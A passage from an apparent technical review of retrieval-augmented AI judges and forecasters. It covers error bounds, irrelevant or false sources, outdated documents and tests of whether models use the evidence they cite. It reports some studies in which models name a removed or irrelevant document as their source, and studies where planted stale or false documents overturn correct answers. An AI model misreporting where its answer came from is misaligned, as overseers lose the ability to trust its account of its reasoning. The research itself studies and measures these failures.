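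The rule avoided some searches. At the 20 percent target, the larger Qwen3-14B answered 45 percent of TriviaQA questions from memory, while the smaller Qwen3-4B answered only 9 percent. When Qwen3-8B searched, the results made it less certain in 14 to 29 percent of cases, depending on the question set. The second threshold helps here by letting the judge abstain when the evidence is confusing.

The team also repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA three months later, and many of the returned pages were different. With the old thresholds, the average error rates were still within the target.

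Another small model produced the ground-truth labels in this study by comparing each answer with a reference, so some labels may be wrong. The error rates are averages over many splits, so they don't show how often a single calibration missed its target. The Clopper–Pearson bound is meant to limit how often that happens.

### Correcting for the search over thresholds

The bound has a 5 percent chance of being too low for any one pair of thresholds chosen in advance. But the system tries a huge number of pairs and picks the one that looks best, so it tends to pick a pair that did well on the calibration set partly by chance. The 95 percent guarantee doesn't strictly apply to that pair, and the results above don't correct for this.

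The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent chance of failure by the number of pairs. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be up to 1,000 × 1,000 pairs, so each bound may fail with a probability of 0.05 / 1,000,000. For 10 errors in 200 verdicts, this raises the bound from 8.3 to about 18 percent.

The cost in coverage is severe, as the results for Qwen3-8B show:

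| Target and method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, uncorrected | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |
| 20%, corrected | 93% | 5% | 100% | 30% |
| 10%, uncorrected | 63% | 2% | 87% | 4% |
| 10%, corrected | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is much too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. They are probably right, but the uncorrected version still isn't a guarantee. A developer with enough labelled cases can avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds on one set of cases and calculating the bound on another, because the bound then applies to a single pair of thresholds fixed in advance.

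### Does the guarantee work for outcome judges?

The same formula could apply to a judge that predicts whether a tenant will be sued. The developer would count a prediction as wrong if the opposite happened. But the guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are independent, that new cases come from the same population, and that the judge and its task stay the same. All of these conditions are harder to ensure for outcomes than for trivia questions.

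**Outcomes arrive late.** Suppose a service handles 100 tenants a month, its judge accepts half the cases, and each outcome takes three months. Collecting 200 accepted predictions takes four months, and the last outcomes arrive after seven months. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the new one would have to be calibrated again. Using only the outcomes that arrive early would bias the sample toward landlords who sue quickly.

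The judge's error rate may change if new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose the judge is wrong in 4 percent of accepted cases in cities that publish their housing rules online and in 20 percent elsewhere. If 90 percent of the calibration cases come from the first kind of city, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.6 percent. If the service then expands and only half the cases come from those cities, the error rate rises to 12 percent, even though the judge is no worse at either kind of case. Training an adviser against the judge can also change the cases, as it did in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

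**Cases may not be independent.** If 200 tenants rent from only ten landlords, one landlord's decision to sue all their tenants could produce 20 errors at once. The formula counts these as 20 independent errors, so its bound can be much too low.

A judge can also meet the 10 percent error target while missing every lawsuit. Suppose 10 of 200 tenants are sued, and the judge confidently predicts "no lawsuit" for all 200. It makes 10 errors, so the upper bound on its error rate is 8.3 percent, which meets the target. A developer would need a separate limit for the error that matters most, such as the share of sued tenants for whom the judge predicted no lawsuit.

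Even an excellent forecaster would often have to abstain. If a tenant's true risk of being sued is 0.43, predicting "no lawsuit" will be wrong 43 percent of the time, however much the judge reads. That probability is still useful to the tenant, so an outcome judge should usually report it instead of abstaining. The abstention rule is better suited to the factual questions behind the forecast. A housing lawyer can check today whether the judge was right that the city requires a deposit, so labels for such questions don't have to wait for a court case.

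## What happens when the sources are irrelevant or unreliable?

A page that a search returns can be about something else, be on the right subject but have no bearing on the outcome, or be relevant but wrong. For the tenant, these faults might look like this:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| About something else | The housing rules of another city with the same name |
| Right subject, no bearing on the outcome | A report on how many homes in the city have old boilers |
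| Relevant but wrong | A blog post claiming that tenants never need to deposit withheld rent |

A relevance filter can remove the first page and perhaps the second, but it will probably keep the blog post because the post is about exactly what the judge searched for. The evidence on these faults comes from medical questions, general factual questions and forecasts of public events.

### How much of the retrieved text was relevant?

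In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check every stage of retrieval for 200 questions. Half came from real patients and half resembled questions in the US medical licensing exam. The system searched research articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia, then gave the top 16 passages to GPT-4o or the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also answered the questions without retrieval.

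Each question came with a list of statements that a correct answer had to contain, and the lists held 1,925 statements in all. The experts compared every statement with each of the 16 passages for its question, for a total of 30,800 comparisons. They counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements.

| | Patient questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
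| Relevant passages | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Necessary statements that some passage supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The exam questions describe a patient's history and symptoms at length, and these details probably led the search to irrelevant sources. Searching with the tenant's full story could likewise bring up pages about boilers instead of rent deposits.

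On average, about 3.5 of the 16 retrieved passages were relevant. GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones, while Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant. Coverage of the necessary statements was only 33 percent, and it dropped by nearly 10 percent when the researchers counted only the passages that the models cited. Of Llama's references, 38 percent did not come from the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not confirm that most of these existed.

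### What happened to the answers

The experts also checked whether the final answers were correct and complete. The table shows how retrieval changed the results, in percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without any factual error | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Correct statements | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every necessary statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Necessary statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

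Most of these losses are small. One percentage point is two answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were correct, so the results are better evidence that retrieval didn't help on average than that it did much harm.

Retrieval did have a benefit that the average doesn't show. When Llama cited a passage that supported a necessary statement, retrieval raised the share of such statements in its answers from 51 to 57 percent, but the share fell from 51 to 45 percent when no passage supported the statement. Llama could supply some of these statements from memory, but it left them out when it had 16 passages about other things. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with smaller changes.

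When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned pages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book villain, and Llama mistakenly described the character.

Other errors were harder to spot because the passages were accurate and on the right subject. For example, both models were asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, they described how long a person stays ill, but with it they described the length of the flu season. In another case, GPT-4o correctly treated a hormone level of 28 as normal, then called it abnormal after retrieving a passage with an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the case. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) reports that search agents often make this mistake of using the answer to a similar question, and that telling them to check every condition in the question reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

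An outcome judge could easily be misled by accurate evidence about a different case. For example, a page might correctly state that most tenants who stop paying rent end up in court, but most of those tenants may have run out of money, so the statistic may not apply to a tenant who withholds rent for another reason. Animal studies are another example, and they made predictions of clinical trial results worse.

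### Do newer models cope better?

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They gave each model between 5 and 100 retrieved documents and compared its answers with those it gave without retrieval. For every model, the answer with retrieval was at least as good in more than 75 percent of cases.

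That result is encouraging, but the measure is lenient because it counts a question as a success even if the model gets it wrong both times. The models also did much worse on customer-support questions that needed long answers, which resemble advice more than trivia questions do. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which compared the wording of long answers with a reference and could count even a trivial difference as a loss. The documents came largely from credible collections such as Wikipedia, so the test is better evidence about irrelevant pages than about false ones.

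Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) studied irrelevant and unreliable sources separately in *DeepStress*. They replaced the search engine with a program that wrote one document for each query and could make it irrelevant or false. They tested 12 systems, including versions of OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini, on 400 questions.

False documents generally did more damage than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, answered 34 percent of questions wrongly when every document was irrelevant and 59 percent wrongly when every document was on topic but false. Another agent, SpiqaDR, abstained on 38 percent of questions with irrelevant documents but only 15 percent with false ones.

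Knowledge from training partly protected the models from false documents. When given only false documents, GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort still answered 60 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly. On a second set of questions, whose answers the models had not learned in training, the systems lost nearly all of their correct answers. The tenant's judge is closer to the second situation because it has no prior information about the landlord.

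The average cost per question also nearly doubled when the documents had one of the faults, partly because some systems kept searching for better documents.

### Does it matter who published the page?

People often judge a page by signs of credibility, such as its references or its tone. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested whether language models do the same. The researchers collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A model read one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", then answered using only these. The researchers repeated this with many pairs and recorded how often the model sided with each paragraph.

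Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or made a paragraph less successful. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question made it much more successful, even when they barely changed its content. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, never saw a web address or a publisher's name, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to a source with a known reputation.

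Newer models respond to the type of source, at least when they have no other information to use. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or organisation. Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users.

All 13 models reversed this preference when the same social media user's table appeared twice, choosing it over the government's version although the second copy added no evidence. They stayed with the government's version when a single copy of the table named two social media users as its sources. A prompt telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition only partly reduced the effect of repetition. Training one small model further and giving it a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79 percent. Merging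 copies before the judge reads them, as described earlier, is simpler when the copies are easy to detect.

Rousseau and colleagues also tested pages that had correct facts but came from disreputable websites and looked disreputable. Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, was right about 79 percent of the time whether the pages looked reliable or not. GPT-5-mini became more cautious. At low reasoning effort, it abstained on 23 percent of questions instead of 14 percent, and at high effort it more often kept searching until it reached the limit.

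Training may explain some of the differences. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) points out that the usual rewards depend on whether the final answer is correct. An agent that ignores a conflict between sources but happens to be right gets the same reward as one that resolves it.

### Doubtful sources in a real service

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions by searching the web. Five social science students who knew the subject reviewed 187 of these answers and flagged at least one source in 35 percent of them. Of their 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthy pages and 23 for irrelevant ones.

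The reviewers most often objected to partisan websites, opinion pieces and second-hand reports of sources the model could have cited directly. In the tenant's case, a second-hand report would be a letting agent's blog post about the ordinance, which is itself on the city's website.

Answers with a flagged source addressed the question and read well about as often as answers without one, with no statistically clear difference. A developer who checks only a judge's explanations, and not the sources, would therefore miss many weak sources.

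### More articles, higher forecasts

Genuine, relevant articles can also make forecasts worse. In the ordinary runs of *The Corroboration Illusion*, two small models forecast 500 public events, with and without news articles from before each forecast date. Of these events, 15 percent happened. The ROC-AUC column, where higher is better, measures only how well a model ranks the events.

| Model | Average forecast | Brier score | ROC-AUC |
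|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| with articles | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.719 |
| with articles | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.750 |

The articles made both models slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but raised their forecasts. The forecasts were already too high, so the Brier scores got worse. Giving every event a probability of 0.15 would have scored 0.127, better than either model.

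The upward push is large enough to explain nearly all the damage. If every forecast rises by the same amount, the Brier score increases by

2 × rise × (average forecast before − share of events that happened) + rise²

For Qwen, the formula gives 2 × 0.16 × (0.33 − 0.15) + 0.16² = 0.083, and its score worsened by 0.091. For Hermes, the formula gives 0.036, and its score changed by 0.034.

The average forecast was 0.20 when retrieval found no usable articles and 0.46 when it found three to five. Events that attract more coverage may be somewhat more likely to happen, but so few events happened overall that this can't justify such high forecasts.

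The models seem to have treated any article on the subject as strong evidence, much as other models did with fans' posts about songs. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* describes related errors in which models relied too much on rumours or the latest news, or lost track of how the question defined the event. In the tenant's case, five articles about evictions in the city could raise the forecast even if none of them was about a tenant with a broken boiler.

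Changing the publisher's name on an article made almost no difference to the forecasts. Schuster and colleagues did find preferences between sources, but in their experiment the source was the only thing that distinguished two contradictory claims.

A prompt can reduce how much articles raise a model's forecasts. The researchers told Qwen that most such events don't happen and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence for it. They also kept only the most relevant articles, at most five per question. Together, these changes improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.184. Qwen still scored better without articles, even with no such warning in its prompt.

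A developer with enough past outcomes could also measure how far the forecasts run too high on average and subtract that amount from each one. On these 500 events, that would bring Qwen's score to about 0.134 with articles and 0.127 without. The correction would remove most of the harm the articles cause, but it would not make them useful.

### Filtering, reranking and better queries

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies for irrelevant passages. In the first, they trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' relevance labels and used it to filter the passages. In the second, they had the model answer the question first and then use that answer as the search query. The table shows Llama's accuracy on five sets of medical multiple-choice questions, with 16 passages retrieved per question.

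| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Filter and new query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU (medical) | 73.8% | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (medical) | 62.0% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% |

Search clearly improved GPT-4o's accuracy only on the two hardest question sets, MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. GPT-4o already got most of the other questions right, so there were fewer errors for search to correct.

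The filter needs expert labels to work well. When GPT-4o did the filtering without special training, it kept only 32 percent of the relevant passages. The trained filter kept 66 percent, so it still discarded about a third. Searching with a draft answer is also risky, because a wrong draft may retrieve pages that support the mistake.

Reranking, in which a second model sorts the search results again by relevance, had little effect in Cao and colleagues' test, and neither did reversing the order. The models received all the documents regardless of order, so reranking may help more when a system keeps only the first few results.

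### Restricting the sources

Einarsson and colleagues also had the Gemini models answer the same questions from an archive of expert-written articles. Reviewers flagged a source in only 6 percent of these answers, although they checked the archive only for outdated articles. The main drawback was that the archive's answers addressed the question just 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for web search. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so a current archive would presumably do better. When the archive lacked the information, the models usually responded that it was missing instead of guessing. On the questions each version answered, the reviewers found no clear difference in factual accuracy.

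A developer who wants to restrict a model to certain websites should do so in the search system, because asking the model to prefer those sites is much less effective. In a separate test, adding a list of trusted sites to the prompt raised those sites' share of citations only from 12 to 21 percent.

The choice of list of publishers also matters. *The Corroboration Illusion* describes a version that kept only articles from the 2,000 most common publishers in the archive. The Brier score barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.248. Publishers that produce many articles aren't necessarily reliable, and the main problem in these runs was how the model used genuine news.

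In the tenant's case, the best restriction on sources would probably depend on the question. The judge could accept only the city's website for the text of the ordinance, but search more widely for the landlord's past behaviour.

### One forecast per document

Another remedy is to make a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any articles, and take the median. This prevents the articles from collectively pushing up a single forecast. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, this improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, still much worse than its 0.159 without retrieval. It also takes more model calls.

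The median protects against one misleading page, but it can also discard one very good page. Suppose the tenant's judge forecasts 0.20 without any documents, 0.20 from each of three irrelevant pages, and 0.33 from the ordinance, which contains the deposit rule. The median of the five forecasts is 0.20, so the only useful page has no effect.

A judge that makes a separate forecast from each page also can't combine facts across pages. If one page explains the deposit rule and another shows that the court has stopped accepting deposits, the judge needs to read both together.

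### Estimating credibility from agreement

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimate how credible each document is from how closely it resembles the others. They convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the squared distance between each pair. The method assumes that there is an ideal, true document somewhere among them, and estimates how far each real document is from it. For documents A, B and C,

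A's distance from the truth = (distance AB + distance AC − distance BC) / 2

Credibility is 1 divided by this distance. Suppose documents A and B are 2 apart, and document C is 6 from each of them. A and B are then each (2 + 6 − 6) / 2 = 1 from the truth, while C is (6 + 6 − 2) / 2 = 5 away. A and B get a credibility of 1, and C gets 0.2. The system can put these scores in the prompt or use them to adjust the weight the model gives each document.

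The researchers tested this on factual questions with three small open models. With the scores in the prompt, Mistral 7B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 43 to 50 percent. Gemma 7B's accuracy rose from 49 to 70 percent on PopQA but fell from 27 to 23 percent on HotpotQA.

The method fails when most of the documents are unreliable in the same way, as Adila and colleagues acknowledge. If A and B are blog posts that leave out the deposit rule and C is the ordinance, the ordinance gets the lowest score. If B is an exact copy of A, the distance between them is zero, and the formula gives both posts infinite credibility. The judge should read the ordinance to find out what the city requires, however many other pages contradict it.

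## Why does a judge leave retrieved evidence unused?

A judge can find the right page and still not use it. In Kim and colleagues' medical test, GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages in its input. A judge that controls its own search may not open a page it finds, or may open it and still give the answer it learned in training. The most detailed evidence on both failures comes from checking facts that have recently changed.

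### Answering from snippets

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as athletes' clubs, companies' quarterly revenue and the text of US drug labels. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so the researchers could tell when a model gave the outdated one.

In one case in August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited an old article on PayPal's website, although the company had had a new CEO since 1 March.

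The team first tested Luna with OpenAI's live web search. It then gave Luna and five open models the same ten saved search results for each fact, testing one of the open models both with and without reasoning. The results always included a page with the current answer, and the models could open pages and search within them. The table shows how often each model answered without opening a page, across all task types, and how often it judged a claim correctly when it gave a verdict.

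| Model | Opened no page | Claims correct, no search | Claims correct, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 53.6% | 56% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 55% | 90% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 54% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 51% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 52% | 92% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 46% | 77% |
| gemma-4-31b, with reasoning | 56.5% | 48% | 78% |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 58% | 85% |

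With the saved results, search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points, even for models that rarely opened a page. Answers were out of date 6.4 percent of the time when the model relied only on snippets, 1.7 percent when it opened a page without citing it, and 1.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened.

Part of that gap may reflect differences between models, since gemma and qwen3-8b contributed many of the snippet-only answers. Luna also did best with live search, although it skipped the pages more than half the time. Live search returned about 23 results at a time, and their snippets may have contained enough information. The link between pages opened and gain from search on FABench is ambiguous in the same way.

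Whether a snippet is enough depends on the subject. The snippets contained the current value for 90 percent of the finance facts but only 8 percent of the drug-label facts, which usually sit deep in a long document. For sports, 72 percent of the facts had a snippet with the new club, but 70 percent had one with the old club. When the open models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20 percent of their answers were out of date, compared with about 2 percent (1 in 48) when they cited a page they had opened.

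The tenant's ordinance is more like a drug label than a football transfer, so a snippet could easily leave out the deposit condition.

### Putting the page in the prompt

Walters and colleagues tested three models on 50 false claims that an athlete still played for a former club, to separate whether a model finds a page from whether it uses it. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

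| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results to choose from | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search, and it avoided all 14 failures when it had the page. A developer could fix this kind of failure by having the system open the most promising pages automatically.

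Qwen3-8b accepted eight false claims even when given the right page, but only one when given no evidence. The low count with no evidence doesn't show that it knew the answers, because every claim in the test was false and a model that rejects or declines to judge unfamiliar claims would also score well.

### How the old answer wins

Walters and colleagues then examined what happens inside a model that has the page but still gives the old answer. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which revises an internal representation of the text. After the last layer, the model converts this representation into a score for every possible next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion after earlier layers, which shows roughly what answer the model would give if it stopped there.

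The prompts listed a few facts about an athlete, including the old club, and ended just before the name of the current club. One version also included the athlete's current Wikipedia page. The footballer Anthony Gordon's old club was Newcastle United, and the page listed Barcelona as his current club. Adding the page raised Barcelona's score in one of qwen3-8b's last layers by 15.6 and lowered Newcastle's by 6.0. The model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

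When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b failed, the new club's score typically rose above the old club's in the later layers, but the old club's score was higher again just before the end. When gemma failed, the old club's score rose first and stayed higher. The table shows how much the page changed each club's score, averaged over the upper third of the layers. The scales differ between models, so the numbers can be compared only within each model.

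| Model | Final answer | Cases | Change for new club | Change for old club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8b | New club | 40 | +9.5 | −7.4 |
| qwen3-8b | Old club | 13 | +3.4 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | New club | 23 | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Old club | 34 | +0.9 | −0.8 |
| gemma-4-31b | New club | 62 | +19.0 | −21.2 |
| gemma-4-31b | Old club | 9 | +5.7 | −0.5 |

Even when the models failed, the page raised the probability they gave the new club, but not by enough, and it barely lowered the probability they gave the old one.

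This evidence is correlational because the researchers compared successes with failures but did not alter the scores inside a model to see whether its answer changed. Some other factor, such as a confusing page, could have caused both the weak scores and the wrong answer. The old club also appeared in the prompt, so a model that repeated it may have been copying the prompt instead of relying on memory.

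Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, used the same technique on open models that read a false statement about a country's capital. The true and false answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This result fits the pattern in the athlete test, but it is also correlational.

### Repeating the question

When a judge searches, many pages of text may come after its instructions. Walters and colleagues tried repeating the full prompt after each page the model opened. In their tasks, the model had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts about a person or drug. They reran only the cases that had failed.

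Repeating the prompt fixed 41 of the 157 failures, or 26 percent. The rate ranged from 1 of 22 for gemma without reasoning to 4 of 7 for gemma with reasoning. The low rate without reasoning is unsurprising, because repeating the prompt doesn't help a model that doesn't open a page.

The true benefit may be smaller, because some failures might have disappeared in any second run, and the test didn't include a rerun without the repeated prompt. It also didn't show whether repeating the prompt would turn correct answers into wrong ones. Repeating the prompt takes little extra compute, and a developer can easily test it on both failures and correct answers.

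### Does an early verdict make a judge stubborn?

A judge may reach an answer before it reads any evidence. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models a sentence that contradicted a fact they might have learned in training, such as the name of a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent.

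The contradicting sentences were false, so resisting them was right. But a judge that states a forecast before searching could resist correct evidence in the same way. Leaving the first forecast out of the prompt when the judge reads the retrieved evidence might help prevent this.

Models followed the false sentence less often when it contradicted a well-known fact. After committing to an answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence 85 percent of the time for obscure subjects and 54 percent for popular ones. The tenant's judge would therefore probably accept a page about an unknown landlord more readily than one that contradicts a familiar rule of tenancy law.

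In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such resistance is justified. They asked fact-checking models for a verdict several times without evidence and counted a model as confident if its verdict never changed. They then showed the model false evidence if its verdict was right and true evidence if its verdict was wrong.

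| Model | Kept a confident correct verdict | Corrected a confident wrong verdict | Corrected an unsure wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 47% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% | 40% |

All four models were harder to correct when they were confidently wrong. Llama3-8B had the worst combination, giving up 70 percent of its confident correct verdicts but correcting only 31 percent of its confident wrong ones. A prompt that simply makes such a model trust documents more would fix some errors and cause others. These models are fairly old. In a separate test of Llama 3 models, the 70-billion-parameter version weighed evidence much better than the smaller ones.

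The wording of the prompt also affects whether a judge uses the evidence it retrieves. In the experiment by Fouilhé and colleagues, rephrasing the question changed how often Qwen3-14B answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. A developer therefore needs to test a judge with the prompt it will use in practice.

Forecasters can also react too weakly to evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compares how small models changed their forecasts after a news item with how the human crowd on Metaculus changed its forecast. The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction, but much less than the crowd's. Part of this difference may arise because each model received one short news item, while the crowd could read everything published since the question opened.

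### When should a judge ignore a document?

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue against any fixed rule for resolving conflicts between documents and a model's memory. They use the example of a search engine that in 2024 showed users advice to add glue to pizza sauce. The advice came from a joke in an online forum, and the model would have given a better answer by relying on what it had learned in training.

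Their argument starts with a simple score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a share f of the documents is right, always following them scores on average

f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

Suppose the tenant's judge is right 60 percent of the time when it answers from memory, which gives an average score of 0.2. If pages on the city's website are right 95 percent of the time, following them scores 0.9. If forum posts are right 40 percent of the time, following them scores −0.2. If the judge finds a city page in half of cases and only a forum post in the other half, always following the document averages 0.35. Following the city pages but answering from memory when there is only a forum post averages 0.55.

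Pham Van and Tran tested existing methods on questions for which they could supply right or wrong documents. They scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. With one Qwen model, methods that usually followed the documents scored between 64 and 72 when the documents were right, and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. Their own system combined an estimate of how often documents were right with separate evidence about how reliable the model's memory was. It scored 45.3 overall, while the best existing method scored 29.4.

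The system needs a good estimate of how often the documents are right, which a developer may not have. It also didn't help when the model had no relevant knowledge, and the model would have none about the tenant's landlord.

The size of a disagreement between a model's memory and a document doesn't show which is right. When the document was wrong, one measure of the disagreement averaged 0.375 for questions the model could answer correctly from memory and 0.367 for questions it could not. On the questions it could answer from memory, a method that trusted documents more as the disagreement grew gave a wrong answer 70 percent of the time when the document was wrong, compared with 20 percent for ordinary prompting.

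A document can also be outdated, correct when it was written but wrong now. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which the correct answer had changed in medicine, law, software or platform policy. One outdated document overturned 30 percent of Llama's correct answers and 37 percent of Qwen's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66 and 75 percent. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

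Dates alone did little to help the models decide whether a document still applied, but the models did far better when the prompt stated when the old rule had stopped applying. In 50 cases, the large Qwen model switched to the new answer every time and the large Llama model at least 47 times. Ahmed and colleagues also changed the models' internal representation of the date on which the question was asked, which changed the answer the models preferred. This is causal evidence that the models used the information, which the layer-by-layer comparison of athletes' clubs did not provide.

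For the tenant, the judge should search for the date each version of the ordinance took effect. A note such as "Replaced on 1 March 2026" is more useful than a publication date at the top of the page.

### Removing and reversing evidence

A developer can test whether a judge uses a document by removing it or reversing what it says, then running the judge again. The table shows invented forecasts of a court case from three language-model judges. In the reversed version, the ordinance says that tenants don't need to deposit withheld rent.

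| Judge | Original ordinance | Ordinance removed | Ordinance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the deposit rule | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Ignores the ordinance | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Reacts only to its subject | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Removing the evidence isn't enough to distinguish the first judge from the third, which raises its forecast whenever it reads about withheld rent. Each version needs to be run several times, because forecasts also vary by chance.

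In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested judges that check claims against Wikipedia. They deleted the sentences a judge had cited and asked it to check the claim again. A judge that relied only on the evidence should have answered that it didn't have enough information.

| Judge | Accuracy with the evidence | Share of that accuracy lost after removal |
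|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained with evidence removed | 96% | 99% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama more accurate but much less dependent on the evidence. Adding training examples with the evidence removed, where the right answer was "not enough information", made it depend almost completely on the evidence. But this also lowered its accuracy on a separate set of climate claims to 75 percent, compared with 84 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

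If a judge's verdict stays the same after a cited sentence is removed, that doesn't necessarily mean the judge made an error. It may have learned the fact in training, or another sentence may support the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues partly dealt with the second possibility by removing newly cited sentences for up to four rounds.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied the removal test to predictions by removing one news article at a time from the prompts of a small forecasting model, 1,303 times in all. In 460 cases, the forecast moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The other 843 removals moved the forecast by 0.05 or less, either because the model hadn't used the article or because the remaining articles contained the same information.

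Reading the judge's explanation or asking it where its answer came from therefore can't replace the test. In experiments described in *Context or Knowledge* (2026), models that had answered from a false document still named that document as their source after the researchers removed it or replaced it with an irrelevant one.

Researchers also have to choose changes that should affect the verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a test that keeps the facts of a legal case the same but asks about a different law. Two laws can lead to the same verdict, so the test is clearest when the correct verdicts differ. In the tenant's case, reversing the deposit rule is a better test than changing the ordinance's section number.

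A change in a judge's forecast shows that the evidence had an effect, but the effect may be harmful. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), removing details about the patient's skin strengthened the target diagnosis in a hernia case but weakened it in a lupus case, where skin symptoms can be important. Only a comparison with actual outcomes can show whether a document improves a judge's forecasts.

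## How does a judge misread evidence that it cites?

A judge can open the right page but misreport its contents, or report them correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the action. Evidence on misreporting comes mostly from checks of the citations in search systems' answers and research reports. Evidence on wrong conclusions comes mostly from legal questions and forecasts of public events.

### Three kinds of bad citation

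Suppose the tenant's judge writes that the city gives tenants ten days to deposit withheld rent with the court, and cites a page for this.

| Citation | What the page contains |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | Instructions for reporting a broken boiler, with no mention of deposits |
| Unfaithful | A deadline of 30 days, which contradicts the claim |
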